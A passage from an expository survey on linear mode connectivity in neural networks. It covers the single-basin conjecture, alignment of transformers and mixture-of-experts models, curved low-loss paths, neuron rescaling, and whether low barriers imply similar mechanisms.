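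The gain was larger for less accurate networks. At epoch 60 of 250, the best blend reached 91.3% accuracy, compared with 90.0% for the originals. At the end of training, the figures were 95.2% and 95.0%. Kiss and colleagues also removed 95% of the weights from trained networks, which lowered accuracy to about 75%. Moving these networks toward their matched partners raised accuracy by roughly 1.5 points.

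It is still unclear why the blended network makes fewer mistakes than the nearer network. At 16 times standard width, the two differed on about 120 of 10,000 test predictions, and the blend usually chose the label that the nearer network had ranked second. About 60 of these changes corrected a mistake and about 40 introduced one. About 41 of the corrected predictions matched the farther network's top choice, but about 39 matched that of an unrelated third network, so the blend does not seem to be copying the farther network's answers. Kiss and colleagues suggest that moving toward the farther network acts as regularization and sharpens the nearer network's own decisions, but they leave this idea for future work.

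## Aligning transformers and testing the single-basin conjecture

Reordering neurons removes nearly all of the barrier between some wide image classifiers. In 2021, Entezari and colleagues proposed that this holds for almost every pair of trained networks, which would mean that independent runs reach the same low-loss region and differ mainly in how they order their neurons. This idea is now known as the single-basin conjecture. Testing it on transformers requires not only reordering neurons but also making other changes to the weights that leave the network's outputs the same.

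### What the conjecture claims

Informally, the conjecture is that two SGD solutions will probably have no barrier between them once one allows for permutations. The formal version applies to networks above some threshold width. Write P[θ] for network θ after permutation P, and B for the chord-baseline barrier. There is a set S that contains a random SGD solution with high probability, and each θ₁ in S has a permutation Q(θ₁) such that

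B(Q(θ₁)[θ₁], θ₂) ≈ 0 for every θ₂ in S.

Here Q(θ₁) depends only on θ₁, so the same permutation must work for every partner. Sharma, Kwok and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation*, point out that people often misquote the conjecture as a weaker claim about pairs. They distinguish three versions:

- **Weak connectivity:** for each pair of networks, some permutation removes the barrier. Different pairs may need different permutations.
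- **Simultaneous weak connectivity:** for two sequences of networks, such as the checkpoints of two runs, one permutation removes the barrier at every step.
- **Strong connectivity:** each network gets one permutation, and all the permuted networks are then linearly connected to each other.

The formal conjecture is stronger than all three. Taken literally, it has the odd consequence that sufficiently wide networks need no alignment at all. Suppose we take θ₁ and θ₂ from independent runs and apply Q(θ₁) to both. Under random initialization and SGD, every ordering of the neurons is equally likely, so the permuted θ₂ is as likely an outcome of training as θ₂ and is probably in S too. If so, there is no barrier between the two permuted networks. Permuting both networks in the same way leaves every loss on the line unchanged, so there was no barrier between the originals either. Strong connectivity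 is closer to what Entezari and colleagues described, where one basin contains a permuted copy of nearly every solution.

Weak connectivity does not guarantee strong connectivity, because the best matches between pairs of networks can contradict each other. Suppose three networks each have two neurons whose input weights point in opposite directions, at 0° and 180° in network A, 60° and 240° in B, and 120° and 300° in C. The best match between A and B pairs A's 0° neuron with B's 60° neuron, and the best match between B and C pairs B's 60° neuron with C's 120° neuron. But the best match between A and C pairs C's 120° neuron with A's 180° neuron. Any consistent ordering of all three networks must therefore pair some neurons whose weight vectors are 120° apart, and averaging two such vectors gives one half as long as either.

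### Evidence from width, depth and search

Entezari and colleagues first measured barriers without alignment. In fully connected networks, the barrier rose with width up to a point and then fell. Adding layers raised the barrier.

To test whether permutations could account for these barriers, they randomly shuffled the neurons of a single trained network. The barriers between shuffled copies were similar to those between independently trained networks, as we would expect if independent runs found reordered versions of one solution. This is only weak support for that idea, though, because mixing unrelated neurons could raise the loss about as much whether or not some reordering would match the two networks well.

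They also searched for good permutations with simulated annealing, which tries random changes to the ordering, keeps those that lower the barrier, and sometimes accepts a harmful change to avoid getting stuck. It lowered the barrier in shallow, wide networks but did much less for deep ones. The results were similar for shuffled copies of one network, where a perfect ordering certainly exists, so the failures in deep networks are weak evidence against the conjecture. Weight matching later gave better evidence by removing the barrier between wide residual networks, but it too aligned only one pair at a time.

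### One permutation for a whole run

Sharma and colleagues found evidence for simultaneous weak connectivity. A single permutation that aligned two trained networks also lowered the error barrier between their partly trained versions at each step of training. The same permutation also aligned other networks in the linearly connected region around each solution. Two runs can therefore keep their neurons in corresponding roles for most of training.

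The permutation also aligned the smaller subnetworks that iterative magnitude pruning produced from each network. When the researchers permuted the pattern of surviving weights from one network and applied it to the other at initialization, the second network trained to the same accuracy as its unpruned version.

These results are weaker than they may sound, because Sharma and colleagues call two networks "essentially linearly connected" when a permutation significantly lowers the barrier, even if some of the barrier remains. A permutation found after training also reduced barriers at earlier steps, but one found at initialization did not reduce them after training. Weight matching relies on large weights, which appear later in training, and it succeeds in the lower layers first.

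There is much less evidence for strong connectivity. Sharma and colleagues aligned two networks to an unrelated third one and found that this also reduced the barrier between the two. The effect grew with width, and they conjecture that strong connectivity holds in sufficiently wide networks. Their experiments measure barriers among only three networks, so they don't show that one ordering works for a large collection.

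### Why transformers need more than permutations

A transformer represents each word piece or image patch as a vector. Every layer reads this vector, called the residual stream, and adds its output to it. Attention heads move information between positions, while feed-forward layers process each position separately.

Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, describe four kinds of change that can leave a network's function intact.

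| Change | Effect | Where it applies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Permutation | Reorders units | Feed-forward neurons and attention heads |
| Semi-permutation | Can also split a unit into scaled copies | ReLU neurons and attention heads |
| Orthogonal map | Rotates or reflects a vector | The residual stream |
| Invertible map | Applies any reversible linear change | Query and key weights, or value and output weights, within a head |

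A semi-permutation is a matrix of nonnegative numbers in which each column adds up to 1 and each row has at most one positive entry. It works for ReLU because ReLU(x) = ReLU(0.3x) + ReLU(0.7x), so two scaled neurons can replace one. But if the two networks have equal width, the matrix is square, and every column must have exactly one positive entry, equal to 1. The semi-permutation is then just a permutation.

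Orthogonal maps add much more freedom. Many transformers normalize the residual stream with RMSNorm, which divides a vector by its root-mean-square size. Rotating a vector x by an orthogonal matrix O doesn't change its size, so

RMSNorm(xO) = RMSNorm(x)O.

One can therefore multiply the output weights of every layer that writes to the stream by O, and undo the rotation in every layer that reads from it. The same O must be used throughout the network. This also works for models with LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean as well, once one folds the subtraction and scaling into the neighboring weights.

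A two-dimensional stream shows why permutations are too limited. Suppose one run stores a feature in the direction (1, 0) and another stores it in the direction (0.71, 0.71). Swapping the coordinates leaves the second direction unchanged, so it can't align the two, whereas a 45° rotation aligns them exactly.

Inside an attention head, the query weights W_Q and key weights W_K affect the attention scores only through the product W_Q W_Kᵀ. Replacing them with W_Q M and W_K M⁻ᵀ leaves the product unchanged for any invertible matrix M. The same is true of the value and output weights and their product. Theus and colleagues compare heads using these products, so they don't have to choose M.

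### Barriers between small transformers

Theus and colleagues tested these changes on small six-layer transformers, measuring the chord-baseline barrier in test loss. Their Vision Transformers (ViTs) classified CIFAR images, and their GPT-2 models predicted text from a collection of books.

| Alignment | ViT, CIFAR-10 | ViT, CIFAR-100 | GPT-2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
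| Activation matching | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Weight matching | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned, with a permutation of the residual stream | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned, with an orthogonal map of the residual stream | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

Learned matching starts from the weight-matching solution and improves it by gradient descent. At each step it aligns one network to the other, interpolates between them with α between 0.4 and 0.6, computes the resulting network's training loss, and adjusts the alignment to lower that loss. The networks' weights stay fixed apart from the function-preserving changes made by the alignment.

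The two learned versions differ only in how they treat the residual stream, so the orthogonal map accounts for the drop in the barrier from 0.45 to zero on CIFAR-10. For GPT-2, the remaining barrier of 0.41 is substantial, since it corresponds to about 50% higher perplexity, but it was measured on a single pair of models.

Learned matching removed the ViT barrier within one or two passes over the data when it started from the weight-matching solution, but a barrier remained after 15 passes when it didn't. Learned matching hardly changed the order of heads and neurons and mostly refined the rotation, so better data-free methods for finding the rotation might close much of the gap between weight matching and learned matching.

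Working with attention products also makes it unclear which line the experiment measured. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes its method as converting each head to its products before alignment. If interpolation then averages the products, the result can differ from averaging the query and key weights. For example, if a head has one query weight and one key weight, the pairs (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both have product 1, but averaging the weights gives a product of 0, as in the two-weight network. The average of two products can also have twice the rank of either, and then it doesn't fit in a head of the original size. A zero barrier on the line between products would still be informative, but it would not give a merged model with the original architecture.

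Orthogonal maps can also align networks of different widths. Theus and colleagues expanded a ViT with a 256-dimensional residual stream to match one with 512 dimensions. They report zero-loss paths after shifting the interpolation coefficients toward the larger model, but the loss rose noticeably near the smaller one. Only part of the line was flat, so the two models were not linearly connected in the usual sense.

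### Public models with billions of weights

*Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, from June 2026, applies learned matching to much larger public models. Most of the language-model pairs come from the Pythia family, with one model trained on a text collection called the Pile and the other on the same collection with duplicates removed. The other pairs are two 1.8-billion-weight models trained on different datasets and two versions of OLMo-7B.

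The method, called dual learned matching, changes both endpoints instead of one. It keeps the order of heads and neurons from weight matching, and it learns the rotation and scale of the residual stream and the invertible maps inside each head. For language models, it minimizes the interpolated model's loss on the training set of WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, with α drawn from the whole range from 0 to 1. The barriers below are measured on test data and use the mean baseline.

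| Pair | Barrier before alignment | Barrier after alignment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-Large, ImageNet | 6.47 | 0.66 |
| Pythia-160M | 6.28 | 0.18 |
| Pythia-1B | 4.60 | 0.23 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3.74 | 0.18 |
| 1.8-billion-weight pair | 7.50 | 0.55 |
| OLMo-7B | 8.10 | 1.53 |

These are large reductions, but the remaining barriers are not all small. ViT-Large's accuracy falls to 69.4% at the worst point on the line, about 15 points below the mean accuracy at the endpoints. OLMo-7B's perplexity rises from about 11 at the endpoints to 52 in the middle. Model size alone does not explain the differences, since Pythia-6.9B has a much lower barrier than OLMo-7B.

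Weight matching alone barely changed the barrier for these models, lowering it from 6.57 to 6.50 for ViT-Base and raising it from 4.60 to 4.75 for Pythia-1B. All the evidence for connectivity at this scale therefore comes from alignments that were optimized to produce connectivity.

### Finding a low line by minimizing its loss

Optimizing the alignment does not invalidate the result, because the conjecture is only that a suitable rearrangement exists, however it is found. The endpoints' losses also stay the same, because the alignment preserves their functions. But for Pythia-6.9B, the rotation of the 4,096-dimensional residual stream has about 8.4 million free parameters, and the maps between value and output weights in its 1,024 heads add another 16.8 million. With that many parameters, the optimizer may be able to improve the networks on the line specifically on WikiText.

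The Pythia results suggest that it did. Along the aligned line for Pythia-6.9B, perplexity falls from 13.2 at one endpoint to 9.7 at α = 0.1, rises to 15.7 in the middle, falls to 9.8 at α = 0.9 and rises to 13.0 at the other endpoint. Blends near the endpoints therefore do much better on WikiText than the original models, probably because the alignment adapted them to WikiText's style.

These dips also make the mean baseline misleading. The loss at the middle of the line is 0.18 above the mean endpoint loss, but about 0.48 above the chord between the two dips. For Pythia-70M, the reported barrier is only 0.06, while measuring from the chord gives 0.45. The convexity gap of Juneja and colleagues would reveal this ridge.

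The aligned interpolation kept some of the original Pythia-1B's ability on other tasks but lost much more than the WikiText barrier suggests, which is a further reason for caution. On a set of science questions (SciQ), the original model scored 83.9%, the aligned interpolation 64.4% and the unaligned interpolation 35.5%. On easy questions from another science test (ARC), the scores were 56.7%, 37.2% and 29.1%. Computing the loss along the same line on text from the Pile would show how much of the connectivity is specific to WikiText.

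Changing both endpoints instead of one lowered the barrier from 0.27 to 0.18 for Pythia-160M and from 1.05 to 0.82 for ViT-Base. The researchers proved that any pair of changes is equivalent to a single relative change applied to one endpoint, so changing both adds no new lines. The improvement therefore came from the search itself. The remaining barriers are upper limits on the lowest barriers that alignment can achieve, and better optimization may lower them again.

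### Mixture-of-experts networks

A mixture-of-experts layer contains several feed-forward networks, called experts, and a gate that sets how much each contributes. Many such layers use only the few experts with the highest gate scores. In *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures*, Tran, Bui and colleagues (2025) studied which parameter changes leave the output of these layers the same. Two such changes are reordering the experts together with their gate weights and adding the same amount to every gate score, which the softmax function cancels. They proved that the gate has no others when it uses all the experts, provided that the experts are distinct and so are the differences between their gate weights. When the gate selects only some of the experts, but at least two, the proof needs stronger conditions.

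Adding a constant to all gate scores has no effect on the barrier, so alignment only has to account for the order of the experts and their neurons. Tran and colleagues first match experts by comparing either their gate weights or their internal weights, then match the neurons inside each pair of experts. Because the neurons aren't yet matched in the first step, they compare internal weights using matrix products that don't depend on neuron order.

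Four experts have 24 possible orderings. In 12-layer ViTs, both methods chose orderings that ranked between second and fifth best on average and achieved at least 96% of the barrier reduction that the best ordering gave. Some of the wrong orderings left the barrier almost as high as it was without alignment. In smaller ViTs on CIFAR-10, alignment reduced the barrier to about 4% to 11% of its original height.

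Tran and colleagues made these networks by starting from a trained transformer, replacing one or more feed-forward layers with randomly initialized experts, and training only the new layers. All the other weights were identical in both networks, so the networks were not independent in the usual sense. Averaging a single layer often produces little or no barrier even without alignment, so the main experiments, which replaced one layer, are an easier test than aligning two complete mixture-of-experts models. The experiments that replaced every feed-forward layer are a harder test, but those networks still had the same attention weights.

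### AdamW and Muon

The optimizer also affects which solutions a run can reach. Unlike AdamW, a variant of Adam, Muon makes each update to a weight matrix similar in strength in all directions. Theory suggests that with weight decay λ, AdamW converges to solutions in which no single weight exceeds 1/λ, and Muon to solutions in which no singular value of a weight matrix exceeds 1/λ. Consistent with this, Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-2 models trained with AdamW had a few unusually large singular values, while those trained with Muon had more even ones.

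They trained models with about 30 million weights on five text datasets, using five random seeds, then used learned matching to align pairs of models trained with the same optimizer.

| Dataset | AdamW, aligned line | Muon, aligned line |
| --- | --- | --- |
| enwik8 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| WikiText-103 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Stories | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| BookCorpus | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| One Billion Word | 0.45 | 0.40 |

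These barriers are close to the 0.41 that Theus and colleagues found for GPT-2, and far from zero. So at this scale, current alignment methods leave a barrier on the straight line, but a path with one trained bend lowered it to between 0.01 and 0.06.

Zhang and colleagues also connected an AdamW model to a Muon model with a bent path. The loss along the path stayed within about 0.06 of the chord, while the singular values changed smoothly from one pattern to the other. Some networks on such paths did better than the chord on text from a different dataset. These results are evidence that the two optimizers' solutions are connected, but not that they are linearly connected.

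This can fail in narrow networks, such as one with two ReLU neurons whose inputs come in opposite pairs, a and −a, with a nonzero target for each. A neuron can respond to only one input in a pair, so the two neurons must divide every pair between them. To change this division, a neuron has to pass through a point where it responds to neither input in a pair. The second neuron can respond to only one of them, so the network outputs zero for the remaining input and the loss rises. Zhang and colleagues constructed a dataset where AdamW and Muon favor different divisions, so every path between the two optimizers' solutions, curved or straight, reaches a loss of at least ½. For sufficiently wide two-layer networks, they proved that the solutions allowed by either optimizer form a connected set, but the paths connecting them may be curved.

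### Low barriers without alignment

The very wide networks of Ito and colleagues had low barriers without alignment because the averaged weights performed both original computations at once. This works partly because most neurons are nearly inactive, and the active ones in two networks rarely overlap. When they don't overlap, applying ReLU to the sum of the two networks' signals gives the same result as applying it to each signal and adding the results.

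Their explanation also predicts what happens away from the midpoint. In a network with L layers, the second network's share of the combined prediction is

α^L / [α^L + (1−α)^L].

With four layers and α = 0.25, this share is about 1.2%, so the blend makes almost the same predictions as the nearer network. The curve can therefore look flat over much of the line even though the two networks have little in common internally.

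This result closely fits the conjecture as literally stated, although the loss barrier disappears only after the outputs are rescaled. Ito and colleagues tested relatively simple image classifiers at up to 32 times standard width, so their explanation may not apply to transformers of standard width.

Independently trained networks can also be connected without alignment if their neurons are identifiable, meaning that separate runs consistently give the same feature to the same neuron. The fixed weights and missing connections that Bürgin and colleagues study encourage this by letting some neurons represent a feature with smaller weights than others would need. Suppose a signal appears at full strength in one input coordinate and at a tenth of that strength in another. A neuron connected only to the weaker coordinate needs a weight ten times as large to respond equally strongly, so training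 will tend to give the feature to a neuron connected to the stronger coordinate.

In their experiments, networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with connections removed but no fixed weights still had high barriers, and alignment lowered these about as well as in standard networks. Large fixed weights gave low barriers without alignment in fully connected networks, and to some degree in ResNets.

The drop in accuracy at the midpoint also depended on the data. Bürgin and colleagues trained networks with 64 hidden neurons and large fixed weights on artificial data that varied in 2, 8 or 32 directions. Accuracy dropped by 46.4, 15.7 and 6.1 points respectively. When data vary in only a few directions, many neurons have similar fixed responses and can easily exchange roles. Each figure comes from only two pairs of networks, but the trend is large and matches the theory.

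These findings support the view that inconsistent neuron roles cause much of the barrier. However, if the fixed weights are much larger than the trained ones, the trained weights hardly affect which ReLU neurons are active, and each layer's output changes almost linearly along the line. That would lower the barrier even if the neurons' roles didn't match perfectly. Bürgin and colleagues also show that very large fixed weights limit which features a network can learn.

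### What theory has established

Entezari and colleagues proved, alongside their conjecture, that two sufficiently wide two-layer networks with random weights are, with high probability, linearly connected after a suitable permutation of neurons. The theorem covers only untrained networks, whose neurons are random draws from the same distribution. With enough draws, each neuron in one network has a close counterpart in the other.

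In 2024, Ferbach, Goujaud and colleagues extended this argument to trained networks in *Proving Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks via Optimal Transport*. They show that two sufficiently wide two-layer networks trained with SGD are linearly connected after permutation with high probability. The proof uses the mean-field regime, a limit in which the neurons of a very wide network behave like independent samples from a distribution that changes during training. For deeper networks, they bound the necessary widths, assuming that each layer's neurons have independent weights. Training generally violates this assumption because each neuron's updates depend on the other neurons.

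The required width can be very large. When neurons vary in d directions, the typical gap between a neuron and its closest counterpart shrinks roughly as m^(−1/d), where m is the number of neurons. Halving the gap therefore takes 2^d times as many neurons, or about 1,000 times as many when d = 10. Real networks could need far fewer if their neurons vary in only a few directions, and Ferbach and colleagues found that the number of directions was correlated with connectivity in experiments.

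In *Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity* (2025), Zhan, Li and Wu obtained a much better rate for two-layer ReLU networks that learn to imitate another network of the same kind, called the teacher. As the width m grows, the barrier after permutation falls, rises and falls again, eventually at least as fast as m^(−1/2), however many inputs the networks have. The improvement depends on the teacher, which gives both networks the same underlying neurons to learn. None of these theorems covers trained transformers, so the evidence that transformers can share a basin is still entirely experimental.

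## Judging whether two networks share a basin

Judging whether two networks share a basin means drawing inferences from the loss at points between them. Some common inferences have short proofs, but others fail even for networks with one or two weights.

### What a positive barrier rules out

If the loss on the line rises above the chord, no convex basin contains both networks, because such a basin would contain the whole line, and the loss along it would stay at or below the chord.

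This argument requires the chord baseline, since a convex loss can have a positive mean-baseline barrier. The conclusion applies only to the data used to measure the barrier, so a barrier in test loss doesn't show that the training loss is non-convex.

Two networks with a small barrier between them can still share a basin in the looser sense of a linearly connected region of low loss. The barrier rules this out only if it raises the loss above the chosen threshold for low loss.

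### What a flat line leaves open

A zero barrier on one line does not imply that the surrounding loss is convex. One example is the loss L(x, y) = y²(2 − x²) for x between −1 and 1. It is zero along the line from (−1, 0) to (1, 0). On the parallel line from (−1, ½) to (1, ½), it rises from 0.25 to 0.5 in the middle and falls back to 0.25, a barrier that measuring only the first line would miss.

Measuring more lines helps, but no finite number of lines can prove convexity. Lanzillotta and Hofmann instead construct "flat oceans", which are convex sets of weights within which the network's outputs on a given dataset change by at most a small tolerance. In the simplest case, an input such as a corner pixel is zero in every image, so the weights attached to it can take any value without affecting the outputs. ReLU neurons allow further changes to the weights, because a neuron's incoming weights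 matter only for the examples that activate it.

In three MNIST networks with 25,418 weights each, Lanzillotta and Hofmann's method found an average of 4,088 independent directions of this kind. If the outputs have a root-mean-square error of e and change by at most ε, the squared-error loss can change by at most 2eε + ε². This bound holds on every line inside the region. For most of these directions, however, the evidence about how far the region extends is statistical, because Lanzillotta and Hofmann sampled random directions and estimated the distance within which at least 90% of them were safe.

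### Two flat lines and a barrier

There can be a barrier between networks A and C even if there is none between A and B or between B and C. An example is the earlier two-weight network y = w₁w₂x, now trained to output 0 when x = 1, so that the loss is w₁²w₂².

| | w₁ = 0 | w₁ = 1 | w₁ = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| w₂ = 2 | 0 (C) | 4 | 16 |
| w₂ = 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| w₂ = 0 | 0 (B) | 0 | 0 (A) |

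The line from A to B runs along the bottom row and the line from B to C runs up the left column, both at zero loss. But the line from A to C runs diagonally, and its loss reaches 1 at the center.

Linear connectivity therefore doesn't sort networks into separate basins. Comparing nine networks with a tenth gives nine barriers and leaves the other 36 pairs untested. Aligning networks B and C to network A also doesn't guarantee a flat line between B and C.

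Curved paths do combine in this way. Draxler and colleagues point out that joining a path from A to B with a path from B to C gives a path from A to C, whose highest loss is the larger of the two maxima. In the table, the path from A to C through B stays at zero loss. A high barrier on the straight line between two solutions therefore does not rule out a low-loss path between them.

### How to build a curved path

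The AutoNEB method of Draxler and colleagues starts from the straight line and bends it:

1. Place a few networks, called pivots, at equal intervals along the line.
2. Compute the loss gradient at each pivot and discard the part that points along the path.
3. Move each pivot against the rest of the gradient, then space the pivots evenly again.
4. After many such steps, measure the loss between neighboring pivots and add a new pivot wherever it rises well above the values on either side.
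5. Repeat with smaller learning rates.

Without the correction in step 2, pivots would slide down the path toward the endpoints and leave the highest part unsampled.

Garipov and colleagues train a curve with a fixed shape. One choice is the quadratic Bézier curve

(1−t)²θ₁ + 2t(1−t)θ₁₂ + t²θ₂,

where t runs from 0 to 1 and θ₁₂ is an additional set of weights. Each training step picks a random t, computes the loss of the network at that point and adjusts θ₁₂ to lower it. For a recurrent language model with a test perplexity of 78.7, perplexity reached 615.7 on the straight line but only 84.0 on the curve.

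Draxler and colleagues connected ten networks of each architecture, trained from different random weights. The table gives average results for four cases.

| Network and dataset | Training loss at the endpoints | Highest training loss on the path | Rise in test error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 0.016 | 0.032 | 0.5 points |
| DenseNet-40, CIFAR-10 | 0.0008 | 0.0046 | 0.3 points |
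| ResNet-20, CIFAR-100 | 0.353 | 0.544 | 1.4 points |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-100 | 0.043 | 0.298 | 2.0 points |

The averages cover the best paths found within each set of ten networks. When AutoNEB returned a poor path between two networks, the researchers could replace it with a detour through others in the set. The averages therefore overstate how well a single search works.

A sequence of low-loss checkpoints is evidence of a curved low-loss path only if someone has also measured the loss at many points between them. *The energy landscape of a simple neural network* (2017) reports that in a network with 136 weights, the loss between neighboring points on a low-loss path was much higher than at the points themselves, because the valley curved sharply.

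Draxler and colleagues suggest that low-loss paths exist because large networks have spare capacity. For example, two hidden neurons are enough to learn XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Swapping the neurons gives another solution, but any path between the two solutions misclassifies at least one input. With a third neuron, the network can make the swap and classify every input correctly throughout. The third neuron first copies neuron 2 and replaces it in producing the output. Neuron 2 can then copy neuron 1 and replace it in the same way, after which neuron 1 can copy and replace the third neuron, which has neuron 2's old role.

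Baturin (2026), in *From Approximation Rates to Loss-Landscape Barrier Decay in Shallow ReLU Networks*, proves an upper bound on the path barrier between near-optimal networks with one hidden layer. The path barrier is the smallest rise above the higher endpoint loss that any continuous path between the two networks can achieve. For networks with n inputs and m hidden neurons, the bound shrinks as m^(−1/(n+1)), so with ten inputs, halving it takes about 2,000 times as many neurons. The theorem assumes bounded input weights and a penalty on the output weights, and it does not cover deep networks.

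By this definition, any path that someone finds gives an upper limit on the barrier, while a failed search gives no lower limit.

### Evidence for independently trained networks

Some of the early evidence has not replicated well. In *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity*, Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026) ran the original AutoNEB code four times with ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. The highest training losses on the paths were 0.52, 0.54, 1.54 and 1.65, compared with the published average of 0.032. Draxler and colleagues' use of detours may explain some, but probably not all, of the difference.

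Tian and colleagues also found that the code released by Garipov and colleagues uses the same random seed for every run unless the user changes it. Two VGG-16 networks trained with the default seed had cosine similarities of 0.45 to 0.98 in each layer, while networks trained with different seeds had similarities near zero. When Tian and colleagues fitted a curve between two networks with different seeds, its training loss exceeded 1.15. The original result needs to be replicated with recorded seeds, although the default setting doesn't prove that the published experiments used related networks, and one failed fit doesn't rule out a low-loss curve.

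Tian and colleagues' own method walks from one network to the other, starting with only some of the layers:

1. Move the selected layers a small step toward the destination.
2. Rescale their weights to restore the original variance, which averaging unrelated weights reduces.
3. Train the network briefly until its loss is low again, then restore the variance once more.
4. Repeat, adding more layers until the whole network moves.

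The researchers tested at least ten pairs of independently trained networks on CIFAR-10 for each of ResNet-18, a convolutional architecture called DLA, and a compact image transformer. Training loss stayed below 0.1 on the paths their method found between these networks, and below 0.006 on one ResNet-18 path after extra tuning. When the researchers moved all the layers at once, the walk stopped at a barrier. Their method also connected a pair of transformers that AutoNEB had failed to connect, which shows why a failed search is weak evidence that two networks are isolated.

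These paths keep training loss low, but test loss rose along the ResNet-18 path. They are also slow to compute. One ResNet-18 path took 21 hours on an H100 GPU.

In August 2026, Yao and colleagues extended the method to a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise, and to NanoCLIP, which matches images with captions. They adapted the layer order to each architecture and used Adam for the retraining steps.

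| Model and measurement | Highest loss with AutoNEB | Highest loss with the layer-wise method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Diffusion model, training | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Diffusion model, test | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| NanoCLIP, training | 6.69 | 0.09 |

The diffusion result is strong for training loss but much weaker for test loss. Yao and colleagues also generated 1,000 images with each of 41 networks along the path, and the networks between the endpoints generally produced worse images than the endpoints did. They connected one pair of networks for each model, so it is unclear how often the method works.

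The walk ends close to the destination instead of exactly on it, so the loss along the short line that remains has to be measured separately. For the diffusion model, training loss reached 0.038 on such a line, slightly above the maximum of 0.034 on the preceding path, which shows that loss can vary along the line between even nearby networks.

Tian and colleagues hypothesize that all solutions found by SGD belong to a single connected region, whatever their seeds or training settings. Their results make this plausible for small image classifiers. The hypothesis is much weaker than the single-basin conjecture because it allows the paths between solutions to curve by any amount.

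### The effect of rescaling neurons

Barriers also depend on how the weights represent a function. For example, a network with one hidden neuron computes f(x) = v·ReLU(wx), with w > 0. For any c > 0, ReLU(cwx) = c·ReLU(wx), so replacing (w, v) with (cw, v/c) does not change the function.

Suppose the correct output is ReLU(x), and that this output has a mean square of 1. The squared error is then (wv − 1)². Network A has weights (1, 1) and network B has weights (c, 1/c), so both are perfect. On the line between them,

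wv = 1 + α(1−α)(c + 1/c − 2).

For c = 4, the midpoint is (2.5, 0.625), where the product is 1.56 and the loss is 0.32. For c = 100, the midpoint loss is about 600. The barrier between two copies of the same function can therefore be arbitrarily high. Rescaling B back to (1, 1) removes the barrier.

Only the relative scale of the two networks matters here. Rescaling matching neurons in both networks by the same factor doesn't change the function at any point on the line, although it does change the distance between the networks and the curvature at each.

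A change of coordinates can have the same effect. If we interpolate the logarithms of w and v, the midpoint between (1, 1) and (4, ¼) is (2, ½), which has zero loss. Whether a path is straight therefore depends on the coordinates, but the highest loss along a given curve stays the same because a change of coordinates only relabels the networks. The ordinary coordinates are still the right ones for weight averaging, because they determine which network the average produces.

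One precaution is to rescale each neuron to a standard form before alignment, for example by making its incoming and outgoing weights equal in size. Weight decay already encourages this because it penalizes w² + v², which in the one-neuron network is 2 for A and about 16 for B with c = 4. Baturin notes that if the loss includes a penalty on the output weights alone, rescaling changes the total loss even though the function stays the same. One should therefore state whether a barrier includes any penalty.

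### Does a low barrier mean similar behavior?

Two networks can behave very differently even with no loss barrier between them. Suppose every training image has a background score x₁ and a shape score x₂ that are always equal, and the correct output is their shared value. The linear model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ solves the task with weights (1, 0), using only the background, or (0, 1), using only the shape. Every model on the line between them has weights (1−α, α), which add up to 1, so the training loss is zero along the whole line. But on an image with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, the two original models output 1 and −1.

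Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) study such differences in trained networks in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*. They call two models mechanistically similar if the same changes to the data, such as randomizing the background, leave both models' losses unchanged. In one experiment, they added a small box to CIFAR-10 images at a position determined by the label, then trained one network with the boxes and another without them.

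Lubana and colleagues found low-loss quadratic curves between the two networks, but the straight line between them had a loss barrier even after activation matching. A low-loss curved path is therefore not evidence that the networks it connects use the same features.

Lubana and colleagues conjecture that if no straight low-loss line connects two networks, even after accounting for the architecture's symmetries, the networks must rely on different mechanisms. They proved this for a one-hidden-layer model with simplified data. They also tested it on networks that relied on a box added to the images to identify the class, by fine-tuning them on images without the box. A high learning rate created a barrier between the original and fine-tuned networks and made the fine-tuned network ignore the box. With lower rates, the two usually stayed linearly connected and kept responding to the box. Juneja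 and colleagues' groups of text classifiers also fit the conjecture.

Lubana and colleagues then developed a fine-tuning method, CBFT, that deliberately creates a barrier to the original network. It also encourages similar internal features for images with and without the box. The table gives test accuracy for networks originally trained with boxes on 60% of the images, then fine-tuned on 2,500 images without boxes.

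| Method | No box | Box in the correct position | Box in a random position | Different image, same box |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 75.7% | 98.4% | 23.6% | 83.4% |
| CBFT | 74.1% | 71.5% | 73.4% | 8.8% |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the network performed well on clean images but still relied on the box when one was present. CBFT largely removed this dependence. Both parts of the method mattered, so we can't conclude from this result that a barrier alone leads to the desired features.

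The conjecture is hard to test in general. If two networks have a barrier between them but respond alike to every attribute tested, they may still differ on an untested one, or a better alignment may remove the barrier. The converse is false, as the background and shape example shows, so the lack of a barrier doesn't mean that two networks use the same features. To find out whether they do, one has to change those features and compare the outputs.

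### Features that interpolate linearly

A low barrier sometimes comes with more structure inside the network. In *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues compare the activations of each layer. Let f_ℓ(θ) be the activations in layer ℓ. Two networks have layerwise linear feature connectivity if, for every layer and every α, some positive number c satisfies

c·f_ℓ(θ_α) = (1−α)f_ℓ(θ₁) + αf_ℓ(θ₂).

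Zhou and colleagues found that in nearly all layers of linearly connected image classifiers, blending two networks' weights came close to blending their features, up to their overall size. This held for sibling runs and for networks aligned by permutation, but not for independently trained pairs without alignment. The two endpoints still had clearly different features, so they had not simply learned the same representation.

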